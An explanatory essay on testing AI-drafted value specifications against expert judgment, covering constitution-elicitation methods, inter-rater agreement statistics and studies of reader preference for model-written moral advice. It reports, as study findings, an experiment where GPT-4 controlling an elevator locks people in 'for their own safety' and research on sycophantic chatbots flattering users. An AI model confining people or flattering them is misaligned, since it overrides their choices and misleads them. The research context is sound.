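# Testing AI-elicited value specifications against structured expert judgment

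## Machine-elicited value specifications and how agreement is measured

A value specification is a written statement of how to act or judge. Examples include codes of medical ethics and, more recently, the documents AI companies write to govern their chatbots. Until a few years ago, people wrote all of these. Language models can now draft them too, but it isn't obvious how to tell whether a model's draft is as good as one experts would write.

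Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer distressed people outside office hours. It needs rules for when the bot should give out a crisis number, whether it should discuss medication, and what it should do when a user asks it to keep a secret. The clinic has two drafts of these rules, one written by a language model and the other by a panel of psychiatrists. Under the model's draft, the bot gives the crisis number whenever a user mentions self-harm, while under the psychiatrists' draft it first asks whether the user is in danger now. Marking the model down wherever it departs from the psychiatrists makes the panel a reference standard, which is a source provisionally treated as right and used to judge a new method's output. Whether a panel deserves that role depends partly on what kind of document the drafts are and how the model arrived at its own.

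### What a specification looks like

The best-known form is the constitution, which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) defines as an organised statement of the principles, values and limits that an AI system should follow, including which take priority when they conflict. Companies use such documents in training. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers, and those picks become the training signal. Anthropic treats the constitution for its Claude models as the final authority on how they should behave. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, combines background values with explicit rules.

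A rubric is narrower and lists criteria for judging answers to one case, often with points attached. For a message from someone who has just stopped taking an antidepressant, a rubric might award two points to a reply that mentions withdrawal effects and deduct three from a reply that proposes a new dose. A guideline covers a class of situations, usually for a human reader, and leaves room for judgment. The simplest form is a set of weights on criteria, such as 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for respect for the user's own decisions, and 0.2 for warmth. Weights fix trade-offs that a constitution may leave open, but they don't define "warmth".

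The same specification can lead to different decisions depending on how it is interpreted. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple who seemed not to know of a virus lockdown asked for the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that confinement was now doing more harm than good. Both actions are defensible readings of the first law. In a test on 5,000 real user scenarios, He and colleagues found that a panel of interpreters judged more consistently after the ambiguous rules were rewritten, or after the interpreters were told which approach to interpretation to take. Comparing the wording of the clinic's two drafts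 is therefore not enough, since "Minimise harm" may appear in both and lead to different replies. It is safer to apply both drafts to the same messages and compare the verdicts.

### Inferring principles from choices

Suppose the clinic has a log in which psychiatrists saw two possible replies to each message and picked the better one. A model can work backwards from those picks to principles that would explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, state the task formally. They look for the constitution c, of at most n principles, that maximises

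agreement(p_o, p_M(c)),

where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices a model M makes when it judges by c. Agreement here is the plain percentage of identical choices.

Their method has five steps. A language model looks at each pair with its recorded choice and proposes principles that might explain it, such as a preference for the more polite reply. An algorithm groups near-identical proposals into clusters and draws one principle at random from each. The model then applies each sampled principle to the whole dataset, voting for one reply or the other or marking the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the researchers discard principles that don't help reproduce the original choices, along with those relevant to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

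Most models already share common human tastes, so reproducing ordinary human choices is a weak test of a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the human labels in a standard dataset, so that the correct answer was the one people had rejected. Their method generated constitutions from 324 reversed pairs. With these constitutions, GPT-4o matched the reversed labels on 61% of 324 new pairs, compared with 34% without a constitution. The constitutions therefore carried information about the choices that went against the model's defaults. In a smaller version of the experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions that GPT-4o had written and used. This is again the problem described by He and colleagues, that whether a specification works depends on its reader.

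The method can't show that anyone followed the principles it finds. Several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. In one dataset, "prefer the numbered list" matched the annotators' choice in 73% of the pairs to which it applied, but it's hard to believe that many annotators held this as a value. If the clinic's psychiatrists picked longer replies because those were more careful, the model might produce a rule favouring length. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a later variant, Grounded Constitutional AI, which draws on people's reasons as well as their choices.

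### Gathering what people say they value

Researchers can also ask people directly. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's using Polis, an online platform for mass deliberation. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, which moderation cut to 275, and cast 38,252 votes.

To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two. The score of a statement is then the product, across groups, of the estimated probability that a member agrees with it:

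GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. One with 95% and 40% support scores 0.38, however large the more supportive group is. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.723, so the first statement would just have missed it. They chose that number only so that their constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution had at the time. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

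Researchers condensed the statements by hand. Two split them into separate ideas, three merged the duplicates, and they reworded the results as instructions ("Choose the response that is most respectful"). By a strict definition this was not a machine-elicited specification, since no model drafted it, but a model can do much of the clerical work. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn 185 guidelines from several sources into principles of the same format, and found that 88.5% of them needed no correction. Some of the rest had changed meaning. For example, a guideline about an assistant that seems like a friend became an instruction to choose the response that seems like a friend.

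A more serious weakness of voting on short statements is that those with the widest support tend to be vague. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticize Collective Constitutional AI for surfacing items such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which almost nobody would reject but which would not help the clinic. They instead had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious questions, among them a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. When someone opened with a slogan, the model asked what they pay attention to when they face that kind of choice, or what a person they admire would pay attention to. It then wrote up the answer as a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants arrived at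 a card.

To order the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write short stories in which a character moves from one value to another, then asked participants whether the character had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link, producing a network of 85 values and 100 links that they call a moral graph. Most participants (89%) thought the graph was fair, even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to write stories that make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so the stories themselves may have produced some of the agreement. The researchers acknowledge that model bias could enter here.

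In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) had doctoral students in sociology grade 20 text interviews conducted by GPT-4o, on a scale where 3 meant what an average human expert could have achieved in the same chat window. The mean grade was 2.95. In a second round, graders who did not know which transcripts came from a human gave the model's text interviews an average of 3.2 and those by trained humans 2.8. With 16 grades on each side and standard errors of about 0.3, that difference is too small to show that the model was better, though it gives no reason to think it was worse. The model dates from May 2024, and current models are considerably stronger.

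The method can also reach more people than any human team could. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in one week of December 2025, and Claude then sorted the answers into categories. The largest group, 18.8%, most wanted AI to help them do better work. Someone would still have to turn this finding about what people want into rules.

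### Writing from training alone

The easiest method uses no respondents. Someone at the clinic asks a model for rules, and the model writes them from its training data, which will include published treatment guidelines, ethics codes and many arguments from the internet. Models already have some part in writing official documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), for example, lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

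A draft of this kind can't be traced back to anyone, so there is only the text to examine. With an interview, researchers can ask the participant whether the card is right, and with a log of choices, they can check the reconstruction on fresh pairs. Comparing the draft with expert judgment has a further problem. If the model and the psychiatrists learned from the same guidelines, their agreement partly reflects that shared source, and it gives the clinic less information than the same agreement between two people who reached their views separately.

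### Two claims that need different evidence

The clinic could defend a draft by claiming that its rules describe what some group, such as its patients, values. It could also claim that the rules are good guidance, and that a chatbot which follows them will treat distressed people as it should. Either claim may be true when the other is false. For example, a careful survey might correctly find that patients want a bot that never contacts anyone without permission, but that might still be a bad rule when somebody has taken an overdose.

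Experts have different standing on each claim. Patients, not psychiatrists, have special authority over what patients value, and the useful outside expert is a survey methodologist, who would ask who was in the sample. (Huang and colleagues, for example, screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, so their constitution represents a somewhat narrower public than American adults.) Psychiatrists can help judge whether the rules are good guidance because they know things the clinic needs, such as which replies tend to calm people and which signs come before an emergency. Much of this is factual, so evidence can in principle show that they are wrong. Clinical experience also informs, but does not settle, the question of how much risk justifies breaking a confidence.

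Developers often treat the claims as one, sometimes reasonably. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. That treats what people value as a reason to revise the guidance, which it surely is, though not a conclusive one. Beltoft and colleagues propose recording the difference in the document itself. A drafting body would mark a provision as "contested", and print the minority wording beside the main one, only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group of people, and concerns values rather than a fact that evidence could decide. The clinic could do the same with the rule about secrets, but not with a dispute over drug interactions, which evidence could decide.

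### What makes expert elicitation structured

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure in which the organisers put defined questions to each expert, give everyone the same evidence, take steps against known biases, and combine the answers by a method that others can inspect. Three psychiatrists who write rules together over an afternoon may give an excellent opinion, but they haven't followed such a procedure. One common precaution is to collect answers privately before any discussion, so that the most senior expert doesn't sway the others. Another is to ask for numbers, because "likely" can mean 60% to one expert and 90% to another. Delphi, in which experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds, is the best known of several protocols.

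The documentation matters for a comparison with a machine because if the clinic knows what its psychiatrists saw and exactly what they answered, it can give the model the same task, and later give it to a second panel. It can't do either with confidence if all it has is a document that came out of an afternoon's conversation.

### Reliability, and three ways to put a number on it

Ratings are reliable if different judges, or the same judge on another day, give the same rating to the same case. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Two psychiatrists who trained at the same hospital may agree on every message and still be wrong because they share a mistaken habit. Low reliability does limit validity, though, since judges who contradict each other can't all be right.

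Raw percentage agreement is the natural measure of consistency between judges, and it misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other. Let two psychiatrists judge 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on 90, and each calls 90 replies acceptable. The counts must then be these:

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
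| A: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that one would expect if each judge handed out the same number of verdicts at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Two such random judges would both say "acceptable" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both say "unacceptable" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is this low because, as the table shows, each psychiatrist objected to ten replies but only five of these were the same. The bad replies are the ones the clinic cares about. If each judge had called half the replies acceptable, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Because kappa depends on how common each verdict is, comparing kappas from different sets of cases is risky.

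The correction for chance agreement also applies to Inverse Constitutional AI. If each of the two replies was preferred about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the 61% that Findeis and colleagues report corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22.

For ratings on a numerical scale the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases:

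ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between judges + residual variance).

An ordinary correlation is unaffected when one judge is consistently harsher than another. If one psychiatrist rates five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale and another rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, their correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC as defined here is 0.83. Some researchers use a version of the ICC that leaves out the variance between judges, which would also give 1, so a reported ICC means little unless the reader knows which version was used. It also matters whether the figure describes a single judge or the average of several, since averages are more reliable.

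Geiecke and Jaravel's grades show that expert judgment can be unreliable on a subjective question. Two sociologists graded each of the 20 interviews, and the correlation between their grades was only 0.41. Leaving out one interview raised it to 0.62. If 0.41 is a fair estimate of one grader's reliability, the mean of two graders has a reliability of 0.58, by the standard formula kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k graders of reliability r. An average grade of 2.95 may still summarize the 20 interviews well, but the grade of any one interview depended heavily on who graded it.

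Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement that chance would produce if one pooled all the ratings and dealt them out at random. Its advantage is flexibility. It copes with any number of judges and with missing ratings, and one can choose how to count a disagreement, so that on an ordered scale a 1 against a 5 weighs more than a 4 against a 5. On the two psychiatrists' table alpha is 0.45, practically the same as kappa.

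These coefficients don't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, and asking the people concerned doesn't always expose it either. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, after which a model inferred their values from the conversations. At the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But the model's predictions of their answers to a standard values questionnaire matched their actual answers only moderately, and consistently gave too much weight to independence and too little to tradition.

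## What it can mean to be as good as expert guidance

Calling the model's draft as good as the psychiatrists' could mean any of five things. The draft might resemble the experts' text, or readers might like it at least as much. It might do as well on formal criteria such as clarity and coherence. It might give the same verdicts when someone applies it to cases, or lead to outcomes that are no worse when the bot follows it. A draft can pass any one of these tests and fail another, so it matters which one a study ran.

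### Five senses of "as good as"

Resemblance is the easiest to check, because software can score how much two texts overlap in wording or meaning. Some researchers score machine-written rubrics this way. But two rules can share nearly all their words and still give opposite instructions, as "Tell the user's family only with the user's consent" and "Tell the user's family even without the user's consent" do on one of the hardest questions the clinic faces. Conversely, a set of numerical weights has almost no words in common with a written guideline, but it might still lead to the same reply as the guideline every time.

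To test reader preference, researchers show people both texts, ideally without saying who wrote which, and ask them to rate each or choose one. But people can prefer advice that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and take their side. Compared with other participants, those who received sycophantic replies rated the quality of the replies 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more inclined to come back. They were also 1.08 points surer that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict they were asking about. Readers might therefore choose a rule telling the clinic's bot to side with the user over the psychiatrists' rule, and the rule they chose might do more harm.

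Formal criteria concern the document itself. *Beyond Preferences* takes several of them from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, including generality, clarity and coherence. AGREE II, a standard checklist for medical guidelines, covers both clarity and how the guidelines were developed. In *Evaluation of the clinical practice guidelines and consensuses on calcium*, reviewers applied it to 24 documents on giving calcium and vitamin D to healthy children. They judged the recommendations in 21 to be specific and unambiguous. However, the median score for rigour of development was 18.8%, and outside experts had reviewed only five of the documents before publication. The reviewers' scores agreed well (the ICC was above 0.80), so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the gap between clarity and rigour. If a model matched these guidelines in clarity, that would not show whether healthy children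 need the supplements.

Agreement between verdicts on the same messages is harder to fake, but it still depends on who or what applies the drafts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". If a model does the judging, some of the agreement between two drafts may come from how the question is formatted. The choice of messages matters too, since the drafts might agree on 95 routine messages and disagree on the five about overdoses.

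Perfect agreement with an expert can also reproduce the expert's mistakes. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. A professional ethicist went through cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment, scored each possible response against four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), and marked one as right. The program then inferred a rule that explained all the verdicts. If the ethicist was too quick to override refusals, the program would be too. It also could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed a single answer for each case.

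The clinic ultimately cares about outcomes, so the proper test would randomly assign users to one draft or the other and follow them up. Users' willingness to act on the advice is no substitute for measuring outcomes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, in which participants discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice and how they were doing. About 75% said they had followed it, but it had not improved their well-being.

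Guidance that most experts would reject can also produce good measured outcomes. A bot that told every frightened user there was nothing to worry about would calm many of them, and it might do well in a study that measured their anxiety a week later. Someone has to decide how much honesty counts before anyone can use outcomes to judge which draft is better. So this test also depends on a value judgment, even though it looks like the most factual of the five.

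### Legitimacy is a separate question

Even if a draft passed all of these tests, its users could still object that nobody had consulted them. This objection is about legitimacy, meaning who had the right to write the rules. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats legitimacy as a separate challenge from justification, which means having good reason to think the guidance is correct.

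The quality of guidance is separate from the authority to give it. A patients' council might have every right to decide when the bot may break a confidence, and still decide badly. A model might write an excellent rule that nobody has authorised it to write. No patient elected the psychiatrists to decide which risks are worth taking, either. Whatever authority they do have, a machine-written draft doesn't acquire it by being as good as their guidance.

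### Grounded Constitutional AI

Grounded Constitutional AI is a useful case because *Beyond Preferences*, which introduces the method, tests its output in several of these senses and reports different results.

The method addresses the weakness already noted in Inverse Constitutional AI, that several principles may fit the same choices. In one example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot replies, a user complained in nonsense words of a "flurk" in their "glooben". Both replies asked politely what this meant. The annotator preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase in English, came across as snarky and dismissive. A model that saw only the choice might infer instead that the annotator liked detail.

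Comparisons between replies also tend to miss principles that a model already follows well, because neither reply breaks them. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons annotators gave in HelpSteer2, but in 11.5% of the answers to PRISM, a survey that asked people in general terms what principles an AI should follow. For words about tone, the figures were 3.6% and 25.5%. The researchers therefore used both sources.

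A language model first turns each annotator's reason into a general principle and splits each PRISM answer into separate ideas. Software then represents each candidate principle as a list of numbers, so that candidates with similar meanings lie close together, and groups neighbours into clusters. For the PRISM candidates, it uses a form of clustering designed to keep groups with distinct values represented. A model then summarises the five candidates nearest the centre of each cluster as a single principle, whereas the older method picked one candidate at random.

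Selection works differently for the two sources. A principle that came from annotators' reasons gets the score

score = correct / (relevant + 9),

where "relevant" is the number of pairs to which a model thinks the principle applies, and "correct" is the number of those in which it picks the reply the annotator chose. Adding 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. One that is right on all nine of its relevant pairs scores 0.50, while one that is right on 80 out of 100 scores 0.73.

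PRISM principles have no choices to predict, so the method ranks their clusters by how tightly the candidates bunch together, as a stand-in for consensus. This is a weak stand-in, because three people who make the same demand in nearly the same words form a tight cluster, whatever everybody else thinks of it. The researchers warn against reading the scores as public support, since the people whose statements they used never saw the final principles. They call the output a candidate constitution, which the people it affects should discuss and ratify, and this rightly leaves the question of legitimacy open.

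The constitution combined the five best principles from each source, for a total of ten. It includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and a principle of impartiality, along with several principles about style. The older method used the same HelpSteer2 data and produced ten principles, nearly all about how to write a good answer, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Directly answer the user's specific request".

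The researchers then ran two surveys of American adults. They showed 51 people both constitutions side by side. Another 50 people rated six principles each, three from either constitution, one at a time and on a five-point scale. Three of the questions appeared in both surveys:

| | Whole constitutions: prefer new / prefer older / neither | Single principles: new, mean rating | Single principles: older, mean rating |
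|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 / 10 / 0 | 4.44 | 4.57 |
| Preference for governing AI | 40 / 10 / 1 | 4.39 | 4.44 |
| Moral grounding | 43 / 2 / 6 | 3.90 | 3.96 |

So 41 of 51 people personally preferred the new constitution, while the second group, if anything, liked the older method's principles slightly better. The older principles had the higher average on all nine questions in that survey. Most of the gaps were small enough to be chance, and the researchers report no significant difference on six of the seven quality dimensions. The exception was fairness, where the older principles led by 0.25 points. (The published interval for faithfulness, meaning how well a principle resists distortion, also just excludes zero, so the count should perhaps be five of seven.)

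The researchers conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people notice an omission only when they see the whole list. Participants most often cited factual accuracy when they explained their choice of constitution, yet the principle about accuracy ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles singly. Someone rating "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own has no reason to mark it down for failing to mention harm. Average ratings were also around 4 or higher on every dimension, which left little room for one set of principles to beat the other. Psychiatrists at the clinic who approve a draft rule by rule could miss an omission in the same way and approve a draft that has no rule about overdoses.

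The constitutions also led to different behaviour. The researchers trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each constitution and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They classed 11% of the answers under the new constitution as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% under the older one. The two copies scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge. The researchers classified the answers themselves, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but the gap is large. Part of the gap probably comes from the extra data rather than the improved method, because only the new constitution drew on PRISM.

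None of this shows that the new constitution is as good as expert guidance, because the comparison included no expert-written constitution. Both documents came from language models, and the other one was a list that never mentions truth or harm. A constitution could beat that list by 41 votes to 10 and still lose by the same margin to one written by ethicists. The survey could easily have included an expert-written constitution as a third document.

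### Readers as judges of moral advice

Several studies compare a model with a human adviser, although they compare advice on particular dilemmas and not whole specifications. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. In the study, 900 lay raters judged advice on 50 dilemmas. They found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

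"Correct" here means that the raters thought the guidance was correct. The published paper's title reflects this by including the word "perceived", but the title of an earlier version said that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance".

Readers' preference for the model's answers is not just a reaction to Appiah's manner. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) had already shown 404 people one question each, from a set of 50 drawn from ten advice columns. Those readers also found the model's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

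Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objected in the Scientific American article that crowd workers may reject an answer because they read it quickly, whereas Appiah had thought about it for a long time. This worry is reasonable for hard dilemmas, where the best advice may be unwelcome on first reading. But someone could raise the same objection to defend any expert answer that readers dislike, so it doesn't by itself show that Appiah was right and the readers wrong.

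A different objection is that readers respond to the prose. It came up most directly over *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Aharoni and colleagues first asked which of two answers was better, and only afterwards which came from a computer. The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained why ten acts were or weren't wrong. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first attempt.

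A sample of 286 American adults then compared the pairs without knowing that a computer had written any of the answers. Each participant's score for a quality could range from −10, if GPT-4's answer won every pair, to +10, if the student's answer did. On average, GPT-4 won about three more pairs than the students on intelligence (−2.96) and two more on agreement (−2.10). The average for compassion was 0.01, essentially no difference. When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. About 70% cited word choice as a clue, and about as many cited length.

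*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the ratings to style. The original study does not rule out this explanation. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had capped GPT-4's length. GPT-4 also did best on intelligence and rationality, qualities that formal prose easily suggests. In the example that Aharoni and colleagues print, a man robs a passer-by at gunpoint, and both answers condemn the robbery. The student writes that the robber "hurt an innocent man", and GPT-4 refers to a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A participant who preferred GPT-4's answer was choosing the same verdict in more formal language, or perhaps with a better reason for it.

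It is hard to tell whether style or content drove the preference, because naming the right that a robber violates adds content as well as polish. Aharoni and colleagues make a similar point, that people use word choice to infer what a message means. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the students' answers in GPT-4's style, keep their reasons unchanged, and see whether the preference disappeared. Even if style played no part, the study would show only that GPT-4 outdid some good first-year undergraduates, who aren't experts.

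*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that test. Its raters had experience giving advice, and included teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. In a first study of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, they preferred replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the forum's top-voted comments. In a second study, a model looked for gaps in the advice and revised it. After revision, the human comments ranked first for overall quality, although GPT-4o's replies ranked first for long-term benefit. The revision could add missing substance as well as smooth the wording, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of style. But it shows that a light edit can close much of the gap between human and machine advice, which would be surprising if the gap reflected much deeper moral insight.

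### How much weight reader preference deserves

The best evidence for taking readers seriously comes from Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They also used Appiah's column but addressed several of the objections above. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style to follow. They chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so it couldn't have been trained on his answers. Dillion and colleagues' study doesn't rule this out for some of its dilemmas. Their participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 members of a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

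When participants rated one piece of advice at a time, GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48. If readers thought GPT-4's advice was worse, it was probably by no more than about a quarter of a point. Researchers should decide in advance how large a shortfall still counts as "as good". When participants chose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, and the interval around their result runs from roughly a third to three quarters, which is compatible with a clear preference for either Appiah or GPT-4.

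There are good reasons to count such preferences as evidence. Questions of value usually have no answer key, and considered judgment is one of the few things anyone can consult. Blind comparison at least protects that judgment from prejudice about the source. Readers can also respond to substance. In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who read both pieces of advice, with the sources named, chose the AI's less often than participants who saw only the dilemma and said whose advice they would want. In those four, Appiah had told people plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had stayed abstract. Readers of the two constitutions likewise noticed that one ignored safety and fairness. And if the clinic claims only that its rules describe what patients value, patients' informed endorsement is close to what it needs to show.

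The evidence that the rules are good guidance is weaker, partly because people's preferences depend on who they think wrote the advice. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, 642 online participants chose the model's advice 53.7% of the time when the sources were hidden and 46.8% when they were named. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whoever had really written them. Hiding the sources addresses this effect, but it can't separate the advice from its delivery. Meincke and colleagues concede that their participants judged both at once, and copying a columnist's style doesn't remove a model's skill at sounding persuasive.

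It is also unclear how much readers weigh reasons when they accept advice. *Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 people accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whether they believed the adviser was a chatbot or a human. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, likewise found that a model's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have put people off. Rating advice differs from accepting it, and someone who compares two answers side by side may well read more closely. Still, these results make it risky to treat a high rating as a sign that the reader has checked the argument.

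Ratings also depend on the question, and Kumar and colleagues found that small changes to it altered the ranking of the models. Their raters put GPT-4o ahead of GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, which seemed slightly lower in GPT-5. For distressed users, sycophancy might matter more than the rest.

Finally, a reader can prefer a model's advice in one case without preferring the rule behind it. The reader might see a single conversation in which the clinic's bot sensibly gives out the crisis number after a user mentions self-harm. But the model's draft requires that reply every time, even for a user who has mentioned self-harm every night for a month and no longer reads anything after the number.

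## Who counts as an expert on a question of value

Treating the psychiatrists' draft as the standard assumes that psychiatrists are experts on all the questions it answers, including when a chatbot may break a confidence. People usually call someone an expert because of their credentials and experience, their reputation among peers, their accuracy on questions with known answers, or their consistency over time. Each criterion works reasonably well in some settings, but mostly on questions of fact.

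### Credentials and the regard of peers

A clinic choosing a panel would probably look for long experience and a good reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether these predict who gets the facts right. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well each would do in a test on the workshop's topic.

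The test had five to ten questions about quantities that the organisers could look up, for instance in unpublished results or regulatory databases. For each quantity, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they were that the truth lay within that range. They then saw one another's answers, discussed them, and answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues scored each person by how far their best guesses fell from the truth.

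The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94 across the workshops, even where most participants had met only that day and had heard about a minute of introduction from each person. More experienced people got higher ratings in every workshop. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. After discussion, the correlation between peer rating and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 (negative means better-regarded experts came closer to the truth), and none of these correlations was statistically significant.

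Burgman and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that status can't identify the accurate experts. The workshops were small, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Five of the six correlations after discussion favoured the better-regarded experts, and their average, weighted by the number of participants, is about −0.18. A test of five questions is also a noisy measure of anyone's accuracy, which pulls correlations towards zero. So reputation is probably of some use in identifying accurate experts. Taken at face value, though, a correlation of 0.18 would account for only about 3% of the differences in accuracy, so reputation would be a weak basis for choosing a panel.

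These were all questions of fact. Nobody has run the equivalent test for values, because there is no list of right answers to compare with the ratings. Ethicists who admire one another's judgment may be right to do so, but an outsider cannot check this with the test that exposed the ecologists' errors.

### Known answers, and agreement as a substitute

Burgman and colleagues recommend testing experts directly, with questions from the expert's own field whose answers the organisers know or will know. The literature on expert elicitation calls these seed questions. The clinic could ask its psychiatrists what proportion of people treated for self-harm return to hospital within a year, but it could not write a seed question about how large a risk of suicide justifies telling a user's family.

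A study might use agreement in place of truth to identify experts. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, asked 70 students to put items in order, for example ten American holidays by date. Their statistical model assumes that everyone has access to the same underlying order, but that some people know it more precisely. It estimates each person's precision from how closely their answers fit the pattern in everyone else's, without using the correct order. On six general-knowledge problems, these estimates correlated with accuracy at between 0.56 and 0.95. Students' own ratings of their knowledge beforehand correlated with accuracy at 0.28 at best.

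This is impressive, but it depends on there being one right order around which people's errors scatter. If five psychiatrists think the bot may contact a family in an emergency and a sixth thinks it may never do so, the same method would rate the sixth as the least expert. That would be a sensible inference if the question were the order of holidays, but the sixth psychiatrist may just hold a different view about confidentiality, and may be right.

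### When experience produces good judgment

Most professionals never take such tests, but people still trust many of them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when this trust makes sense. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about a great deal but found that they mostly agreed.

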